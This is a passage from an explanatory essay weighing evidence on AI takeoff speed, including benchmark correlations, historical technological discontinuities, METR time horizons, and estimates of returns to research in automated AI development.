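These correlations can be misleading, however. Among children aged 5 to 15, those with bigger feet read better, because both feet and reading ability grow with age. Newer AI models likewise beat older ones at almost everything, and Epoch AI warns that comparing models released years apart raises the correlations. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the main factor's share of the variation the tests have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. One factor still dominated after the adjustment, and the sample was too small to be sure that its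 share had really fallen.

The link between abilities may also be weakening. Krakauer (2026) finds in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that a single factor explained 92% of the variation in scores on four tests among models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It explained 64% among models released after September 2024, when companies began to train models specifically for reasoning. These figures come from only eight and four models respectively, so they are little more than a reason to collect more data.

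Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds a second, much smaller pattern in model scores besides general capability. Some models, typically Anthropic's Claude, are unusually good at carrying out tasks on their own but weaker at vision and mathematics. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) likewise concludes that one number predicts a model's scores well but misses some specialisation.

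A high correlation also doesn't show that progress in one domain causes progress in another. Companies train each model on mathematics, code, law and conversation together, and a company with more money can improve its models in all of these domains. To find out whether skill spreads by itself, researchers have to train a model in one domain and test it in the others.

### Does training in mathematics improve anything else?

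Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 publicly available reasoning models. Most of the models that had become good at mathematics had not improved in other domains. Training method seemed to matter more than model size, so the researchers ran a controlled experiment.

The researchers trained copies of one medium-sized model on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate correct solutions written by a stronger model. Another learned by reinforcement, with a reward for each correct answer. The table gives average scores on four tests of each kind.

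| Type of test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 28% | 50% | 54% |
| Other reasoning, such as science, code and planning | 30% | 45% | 51% |
| Other tasks, such as conversation and following instructions | 46% | 21% | 53% |

When trained by imitation, the model learned mathematics but lost much of its ability to hold a conversation. Reinforcement learning improved its performance on all three types of task, apparently because it changed the model's existing behaviour much less.

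Yin and colleagues also found that skill spread from mathematics to code. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, almost none of which involved programming, raised their model's score on a coding test from 58.5% to 82.9%. But training on conversation raised it to 82.3%, and only 1,000 conversation prompts were enough to produce most of that training's gains in mathematics and code.

A thousand conversations can hardly teach a model to program, so the training more likely brought out an ability the model had already learned from code on the internet. If so, these experiments show that a little practice in one domain can improve how a model uses its knowledge of others, but not that superhuman skill in mathematics would produce superhuman skill in biology. Both experiments also used models much smaller than the leading ones.

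### One domain might be enough

Superhuman skill in one domain might not need to spread if that domain were AI research. Unlike a superhuman Go program, a superhuman AI researcher could produce systems that learn other subjects faster. For instance, it could find a training method that needs a tenth as many biology experiments, which would be a gain in intelligence by Chollet's definition. That would weaken Hanson's objection that success at one task is very different from outgrowing the world economy.

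AI research also looks easier to automate than most work. Chan and colleagues point out that it takes place mainly on computers and has many clear measures of success. AI companies know this work better than any other kind, have detailed data on how their staff do it, and would gain a large advantage over their rivals by automating it.

Even a better learner would need facts about the world, and a five-year drug trial would still take five years. Chan and colleagues accept that AI could become superhuman in narrow domains such as mathematics and computer security long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond.

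AI research belongs somewhere between software and biology in the table of domains. An AI agent can change a few lines of code and immediately test them on a small model, but it may have to wait three months or more for a training run to finish before it learns whether the change works at full scale.

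## How often do technologies, and AI itself, break from trend?

Nobody has yet seen AI take over AI research, so forecasts of what would follow rely on indirect evidence, some of it from older technologies. If those technologies rarely jumped far ahead of their trends, anyone who predicts such a jump in AI needs a good reason to think AI is different.

### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts looked for jumps in 38 trends from 21 areas of technology, including bridges, books and messages across the Atlantic. The researchers collected possible cases from their own knowledge, online searches and a public bounty for suggestions. For each case, they chose a measure with usable historical data, then calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have equaled each jump.

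| Kind of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 10 years | 88 | 20 |
| At least 100 years | 39 | 15 |
| At least 10 years, and robust | 20 | 16 |
| At least 100 years, and robust | 14 | 12 |

Ten events caused all 14 jumps in the last row. The earliest was an Egyptian pyramid from about 2650 BC, and the latest was a superconductor discovered in 1987. Most of the other jumps departed from trends so noisy or poorly documented that a surprising data point meant little.

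The largest jump since 1900 came from nuclear weapons. Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same job as one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives rose from roughly 0.5 to 2. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, reached about 4,500. At the earlier rate of a fourfold gain every thousand years, that increase would have taken about 5,500 years. AI Impacts estimates about 7,000 years.

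*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) suggests several reasons why the jump to nuclear weapons was so large. Nuclear fission was a newly discovered source of energy, and it releases far more energy per kilogram than any chemical reaction. By the time physicists understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth a huge effort to build one, and the United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on the project. A chain reaction also needs a minimum amount of material, so there was no useful smaller bomb to build first. But nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper source of explosive power, so the jump may not appear in a measure of cost.

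People still disagree about how to interpret this case. In a discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that much of the work was producing enough uranium and plutonium, so the physics of the chain reaction does not fully explain the suddenness. Another replied that anyone can make a historical jump disappear by choosing a convenient measure and period. That is true, but such choices can also make a jump appear.

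The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was a different kind of jump. Ocean liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in 1919. The flight took about 16 hours, at an average of roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts estimates that it equalled 351 years of progress, at the previous rate, in the speed of carrying a military payload across the ocean.

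Aeroplanes had become faster gradually. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, a speed that liners reached in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend. But no early plane could fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed. When planes could, sixteen years of gains in their speed showed up in the transatlantic record all at once. Grace points out that intercontinental missiles broke the same record in a similar way in 1957, and that someone who followed the progress of rockets could have predicted it.

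### What the base rate can tell us

AI Impacts treats its counts as a loose upper bound on how often technology jumps in general, because it chose trends in which it expected to find jumps.

On average, each trend had a robust jump of at least 100 years about once per thousand years. At that rate, a given trend would have a 2% chance of such a jump within twenty years. The selection of cases inflates this figure. But some of the records cover thousands of years in which little changed, and most of the jumps came after 1800, so the figure may be too low for modern technology. We can't tell which error is larger. Although these jumps were rare, they supplied 14% of all the progress in an average trend.

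Sixteen of the trends tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and these averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. An engineer with enough money can build a very large ship, but suddenly making shipping better in every respect is much harder. General intellectual ability is closer to overall performance than to a single feature, which is some reason to expect fewer jumps in it.

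Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in rate, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. The superconductor of 1987 worked at a temperature that the old trend would have reached 140 years later. Afterwards the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. Grace describes this pattern as a quick observation that someone should check. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a warning of faster progress.

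Only two of the trends concerned AI, chess and the error rate in an image-recognition contest, and neither contained a ten-year jump. The image-recognition trend is weak evidence because it was only two years old when the neural network AlexNet won the contest in 2012. AlphaGo, which AI Impacts did not study, was probably about five years ahead of its trend.

### Would weaker versions come first?

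Nuclear weapons show that a technology can break from trend, and Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued for years about whether AI will too. Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will probably build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would already transform the world, so he expects the economy to speed up a great deal before the most powerful systems arrive.

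He calls a takeoff slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. AI Impacts quotes him as adding that an eight-year doubling should similarly come before a two-year one.

Suppose world output grows by 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 100% in successive years. Output is about 2.6 times larger after the first four years, so this is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test. If growth is instead 3%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 100%, output rises by only 43% in the first four years, and the takeoff is fast even though growth accelerated throughout. World output now grows by about 3% a year, a rate that doubles it in about 23 years.

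Yudkowsky accepts that weaker versions will exist but doubts that they will have much effect. His example is the first nuclear reactor, at the University of Chicago. The pile was nearly identical an hour before it could sustain a chain reaction. A 2% difference in how many more fissions each fission causes, on average, can decide whether the reaction dies out or runs away. At 0.99, a million fissions dwindle to about 43 after a thousand rounds, while at 1.01 they grow to about 21 billion.

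He also points to human evolution, the precedent he had used against Hanson. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains and have much the same basic design, but only humans developed science and industry. A fairly small improvement in AI might likewise have an enormous effect.

Christiano replies that chimpanzees are bad at science largely because natural selection favoured survival and reproduction in their surroundings rather than technological ability. If selection had favoured technological ability from the start, earlier apes would have had more of it and the step to humans would have looked smaller. AI developers do aim at useful abilities, and they have a strong incentive to find any easy change that would greatly increase them.

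This reply is stronger the more closely AI training resembles deliberate selection for the abilities in question. A company that trains a model to write code will notice its code gradually improving. But companies also train models to predict text, and many other abilities have appeared as by-products, much as technology did in human evolution. An ability that nobody was measuring could still surprise them.

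The reactor analogy also has a weakness. A pile just below the threshold produces almost no power, but companies already pay a great deal for AI that cannot run its own development. That counts against the idea that AI is useless until it crosses some threshold. The self-improvement loop could still have a threshold, because growth fades if the exponent is slightly below 1 but keeps accelerating if it is slightly above 1.

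Christiano's test is hard to bet on because the result might not be known until very late. Yudkowsky remarked that an AI consuming the solar system in a few days would technically be the first one-year doubling of world output. Christiano was willing to bet that rapid growth would come before the end of the world, but admitted that he would have to pay out just before the end.

### The Olympiad forecasts

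In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky found a question that would resolve sooner, which was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at an International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) from 2022 to 2025. The IMO is a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, with six problems over two days. Christiano put the chance at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Christiano published both forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in 2022, along with a 4% forecast that an AI would solve a contest's hardest problem.

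In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Neither model solved the sixth problem, which was the hardest. OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access, according to the company's statement in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. Christiano agreed that the gold-medal question had resolved yes.

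Yudkowsky had given AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano had. If their forecasts followed from their broader views, someone who trusted those views equally beforehand should now favour Yudkowsky's by two to one. Had no AI won gold, the odds would have shifted toward Christiano by only about 10%, because both men had thought that more likely. But neither had thought about the question for long, and Christiano said it would be reasonable to change one's mind much less than these odds imply.

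Gold came earlier than Christiano expected, but not necessarily as a jump. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) compares the problems using difficulty ratings from the American team's coach, Evan Chen. The models solved five problems rated 25 or less and failed to solve the sixth, rated 50. Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 in May, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before. The winning models were more reliable than earlier ones, since each had only one attempt, but the contest gave them little chance to show a new ability.

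Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. He had also warned that the result would provide little evidence about whether progress is smooth in fields where many people work, because few people had worked on automated proofs and there was almost no trend to extrapolate. By 2025 several wealthy companies were competing, and the previous year's results had made a gold medal much less surprising. The outcome is good evidence that AI can progress faster than a careful forecaster expects, but weak evidence about sudden jumps.

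### Do abilities appear suddenly in larger models?

Researchers had a related argument about model size. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller language models lacked it and larger ones had it. For example, small versions of GPT-3 could hardly do three-digit arithmetic, but accuracy rose sharply in the larger versions.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the scoring produced most of these jumps. If an answer counts only when every digit is right, steady gains on each digit can look like a leap, as in the earlier example of a ten-step task. When they gave partial credit, many of the jumps became smooth curves. More than 92% of the apparent jumps in one large collection of tests came from two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

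They were right that many jumps depended on the measure, but an answer with one wrong digit may still be useless.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it scores AI models on this scale. METR mostly pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%.

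A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. A model with that horizon also doesn't have an even chance at every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon METR first put at 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of roughly that length and always failed at another third.

The horizon has grown exponentially, but the rate depends on the start date used. METR (2026) recalculated the trend in January with more long tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and the last column below shows how long the horizon would be two years later if each trend continued.

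| Trend measured from | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon two years after Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 4 working weeks |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 14 working weeks |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 88 working weeks |

METR later corrected a mistake that had slightly raised recent horizons, so the fastest of these rates is probably a little too high, but the slope has still become steeper. One explanation, in *METR Time Horizons*, is that companies were quickly increasing the share of their computing power used for reinforcement learning. Once that share is large, it can't keep growing at the same rate, so horizon growth should slow again in 2026 or 2027.

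The data do not show a large step. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and raised the horizon from about five hours to 12. This surprised at least one forecaster. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a prediction of 24 hours for the end of 2026, and Opus 4.6 reached half of that in February. But the rise equals about eight months of progress on the trend since 2019, or under four months on the trend since 2024. Subtracting the time between releases leaves a jump of one to six months, far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

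METR can no longer measure the best models well with these tasks. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its January set and had to estimate the rest. If a model solves nearly everything in the set, METR can't tell a modest improvement from a huge one, so it could miss a real jump.

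In a later study, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, which the study did not test.

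Using 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty for AI. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI, so extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in 2023, so some of the rapid growth soon afterwards may have been easy to achieve. Growth beyond half an hour was harder, and the chart may understate it.

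METR published a new assessment on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse at tasks that needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

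Progress on ordinary work may be even slower. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI on real research tasks. From June to October 2026, the length of task that AI completed with 80% success grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Four months is a short period, and staff may give better models harder work, which would hide some of their improvement. But real tasks also have unclear goals and depend on knowledge a newcomer lacks, and METR designed most of its original tasks to avoid both. The steeper slope is therefore well supported for tasks a computer can check, but much less so for research as a whole.

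### Cyber tasks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks how well AI systems carry out computer attacks on their own. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that recent models did better than expected from the trend since 2024.

A few results above a trend could be a one-time jump, the start of a steeper trend, or luck, and telling these apart requires results from several more models. If Grace's pattern applies to AI, a steeper trend is more likely after such a result than before it. Even a clear jump would be limited to one domain where success is easy to check, as AlphaGo's was.

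### A steeper slope in the capability index

Epoch AI's broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, so a single test is less likely to make it jump. Epoch AI found that the best score rose roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. With data up to September 2026, it put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

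| Model | Date | ECI | Points per year since the model above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

Epoch AI's fit to all the record scores since late 2024 is close to a straight line, so the index shows one change of slope and no large jump. The rates in the last column seem to keep rising, but rates between individual models depend heavily on which ones we pick. If the old rate was about 8 points a year, the faster rate had put AI roughly two years ahead of the old trend by September 2026, and no single model accounted for most of the gain.

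A later measurement covers only Anthropic. Researchers spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8.

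This does not contradict the steady rate in Epoch AI's index, which combines published models from all companies. METR also had scores for three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single step at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. With the unreleased models included, the scores look more like a steeper line.

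A faster rate over one year may not last. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the recent acceleration look larger than it is. The index includes only tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate how much the models have improved at other tasks. METR still estimated that Anthropic's overall rate of progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the increase to the company's use of its own AI.

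## Could automated AI research cause an intelligence explosion?

METR estimates that Anthropic has roughly doubled its rate of progress by using its own AI. If that is right, ten years of progress at the old rate would now take five, which is still far from an intelligence explosion. An explosion would require faster research to produce AI that speeds up research again, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the work.

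### A workforce that grows with its own results

Chan and colleagues focus on software, which here includes algorithms, code, training data and the way a laboratory organises its research. A company can use an improved model in its research almost immediately, whereas a better chip design takes years of manufacturing and construction to put into use. In the software loop, better AI systems act as a larger and faster research workforce, which builds better AI systems.

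The automated workforce could be very large. Language models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion of them a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one working day. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens a day would be enough to run 20 million AI researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of people the leading companies employ.

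This calculation assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models. OpenAI would also have to stop serving its customers to use all of that computing power for research.

The workforce would then grow as models became cheaper to run. The price of running a model at a fixed level of ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, though cheaper hardware explains part of this. A fixed budget would pay for 100 times as many AI researchers after about two years at the slowest rate, or about eight months at the fastest. The number of human researchers in the United States took seventy years to grow 100-fold.

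But a hundred times as many researchers make fewer than a hundred times as many discoveries, because they repeat each other's work and use up the easy ideas. They also need computers for their experiments, and they may have to wait for people or slow processes.

### Do the returns to research exceed one?

In Jones's equation, λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Their ratio, r = λ/β, is called the returns to research effort. A 1% increase in cumulative research effort raises software efficiency by r%. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1. Since the growth exponent is p = 1 + λ − β, r is above 1 exactly when p is above 1.

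If r is 1.5, doubling the total research effort makes software about 2.8 times as efficient. The same chips can then run 2.8 times as many AI researchers, which is more than enough for the next doubling. If r is 0.7, the same doubling of effort supports only 1.6 times as many, and progress slows.

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast the research effort behind it grew. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill did this for three areas of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), and their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. Tadepalli lists two of these estimates alongside results from Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, who studied computer vision, and from Ege Erdil and colleagues, who studied chess programs.

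| Area | Researchers | Central estimate of r | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. The central estimate for chess is below 1, so a chess program that did all the research on chess programs would probably have improved more and more slowly.

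Chan and colleagues work out what would follow from Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency takes about 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly the recent pace for software that trains models. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, which would be an intelligence explosion.

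The 17-month figure depends on an odd value of λ, 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Jones's λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If we keep the same r and lower λ to 1, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates also depends on λ.

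The estimates of r could also be wrong in either direction. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each area, which misses useful work in neighbouring fields. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the gains they credit to research may have come from bigger computers, which would make their estimates of r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after a model's main training phase, such as better tools for it to use, and this makes them too low.

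Another limitation is that the estimates concern the computing power needed to train a model, while the number of automated researchers depends on the computing power needed to run one. Nobody knows whether r is similar for both.

### More researchers or better ones?

Tadepalli argues that using a single r obscures two separate requirements. AI has to become more efficient at the research tasks it can already do, and it has to become capable of a larger share of research tasks.

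Efficiency alone is not enough because the remaining human tasks would limit the pace of research, however efficient AI became at the rest. Capability alone is not enough either. Without efficiency gains, the same chips would always support the same number of AI researchers, and each new task they took on would leave fewer for the others. A workforce of fixed size can't keep up exponential progress while ideas get harder to find.

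He therefore calculates a separate return for each, and both must exceed 1. He gets 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). When he drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns that the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, which is noisy and mostly describes the past.

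The capability figure is probably less reliable than it looks. Tadepalli derives it from METR's time horizons, assuming that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none longer. On that assumption, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. But models fail at some short tasks and succeed at some long ones, and METR's tasks mostly leave out the judgement that research needs. If a few short tasks remained unautomated for years, the share of work left to humans would shrink much more slowly.

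The efficiency figure is one growth rate divided by another that is nearly equal to it, so a small error in either can move the result across the threshold. Published estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten. Tadepalli finds that learning this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether his model produces an explosion, compared with 24% for all his other inputs combined.

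His model also leaves out the computing power that researchers use for experiments, which may be the most serious limit of all.

### Computing power for experiments

Researchers usually have to test a new training method to find out whether it works. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of its models. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Millions of automated researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

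Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined this problem in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025). They used changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power to estimate how easily one can replace the other. Their estimates range from hardly at all to quite easily, so the data do not resolve the question.

Whether automated research could cause an intelligence explosion depends largely on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Suppose a useful test needs 1% of the computing power that trains a company's leading model. An algorithm that halves the computing power needed for the test also halves what is needed to train the model. The company can then train a model that is twice as demanding, and a useful test of it needs as much computing power as before. The same chips can therefore never run more tests, however good the algorithms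 become. From limited data, Chan and colleagues tentatively conclude that software alone could not produce an explosion under this assumption.

If small tests are enough, the limit largely disappears. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and AI might find better ways to do it. But a method can work well in a small model and fail in a large one, which small tests would not reveal.

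*On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, describes a related problem. Many software improvements help mainly at large scale. The transformer, for example, brings big gains when a company trains a model with a lot of computing power but fairly small ones when it uses little. The paper estimates that efficiency in the main training phase improves about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some apparent software progress may therefore depend on a steady supply of larger computers.

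Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the equation C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is computing power. If T is 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100. Raising A from 10 to 1,000 then adds nothing unless T also rises, so an automated laboratory could produce much better algorithms and lack the computing power to benefit from them.

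They also suggest an interpretation more favorable to an explosion. Researchers may have found methods that suit large computers because companies kept building larger computers. If computing power stopped growing, both researchers and AI systems would have more reason to look for methods that suit small computers. There is little evidence either way, because the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

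### Data, human tasks and slow processes

Chan and colleagues report that after 2028, the amount of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress. This shortage affects AI research less than most fields, because an agent can generate its own data by changing a program and measuring the result. But the researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of the past progress credited to algorithms came from better data. Some of it came from filtering out bad text, a gain that companies can make only once.

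Hard-to-automate tasks limit the speed of research, but the limit rises as AI takes over more of the work. If AI does 90% of the work instantly one year and 99% the next, the maximum speed-up rises from tenfold to a hundredfold. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek find in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026) that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could produce explosive growth even while some tasks needed people. Their result is a mathematical condition, and nobody has good data on which tasks will stay with people or for how long.

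Davidson and his co-authors also include a financial feedback loop. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, which are used to improve AI further. This loop eases the shortage of computing power, but it is slower than the software loop because it requires building data centres. In the United States, local opposition helped stop at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

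Training time is harder to get around. The largest training runs can take three months or more. But in the calculation that gave a tenfold speed-up after 17 months, the third doubling takes less than three months and the ninth takes about two weeks. The equation reaches its finite-time singularity about two months after the ninth doubling, so the forecast relies on the model very close to the point where it must fail.

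Laboratories could avoid some of the waiting by continuing to improve a model after its main training phase, or by training more efficiently so that it reaches a given level of ability sooner. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go. If every doubling needed a new three-month training run, progress could become only one and a half times as fast as at the start of their calculation, well short of ten times.

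### How strong is the loop today?

Most estimates of r apply only after AI has taken over all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop could already sustain itself at the present level of automation. They multiply three numbers, one for each stage of the loop:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on AI capability > 1

If the product is above 1, each round of improvement is more than enough to produce the next, and progress keeps accelerating even without additional human researchers or computing power.

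They set the return to research at 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They set the last number at 6.5, based on how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rise with computing power. Across many models, ten times as much training compute is associated with about 15 more points, and they assume that software ten times as efficient would have the same effect.

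That leaves x, the effect of AI capability on research effort, which nobody has measured well. For 1 × 6.5 × x to exceed 1, x must be above about 0.15, meaning that one more ECI point must raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough comparison starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When it came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is below the threshold. Reaching it would take about a ninefold gain.

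The fourfold figure is weak. It comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The median respondent estimated producing four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. The poll also asked about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

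It is also unclear how much research speeds up when staff get more done. Experiments still need chips, so four times the output per person is less than four times the research effort. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling its overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. The article casts doubt on this and offers a guess that making the staff's work about five times as fast would be enough. These estimates differ so much that even a perfect survey of staff productivity would leave the strength of the feedback loop uncertain.

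The 9% is also an average, so it may hide a recent increase. Suppose the first ten points made staff 1.5 times as productive, and the next six raised that to four times. The early points would have added about 4% each and the later ones about 18%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has in fact been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

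The return to research is no firmer. If research inputs triple each year, different published estimates of efficiency growth give quite different thresholds:

| Efficiency gain per year | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | about 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | about 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | about 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | about 7% |

Anson Ho's tenfold estimate, published in 2026, would put the threshold below 9%, and the loop would already sustain itself. But research inputs may also be growing faster than threefold. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If inputs grew faster, each unit of input achieved less, which would raise the threshold again.

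Even the figure of 6.5, the best measured of the three, is based on the assumption that better software and more computing power are interchangeable, and Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that they aren't. The gap between 9% and 15% is therefore too small to show that the loop is still below the threshold.

An experiment by Tom Cunningham and others at METR gives more direct evidence of diminishing returns. They had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Human contributors needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. If AI research in general works like this, a laboratory can't get much further by running more copies of the same agent and has to wait for a better one.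 But the agents' results come from a single run on one small task.

### An explosion in AI research alone

Cunningham and colleagues also consider an acceleration that most people would hardly notice. They separate narrow capabilities, which are useful for improving algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy, and the loop requires only the narrow ones.

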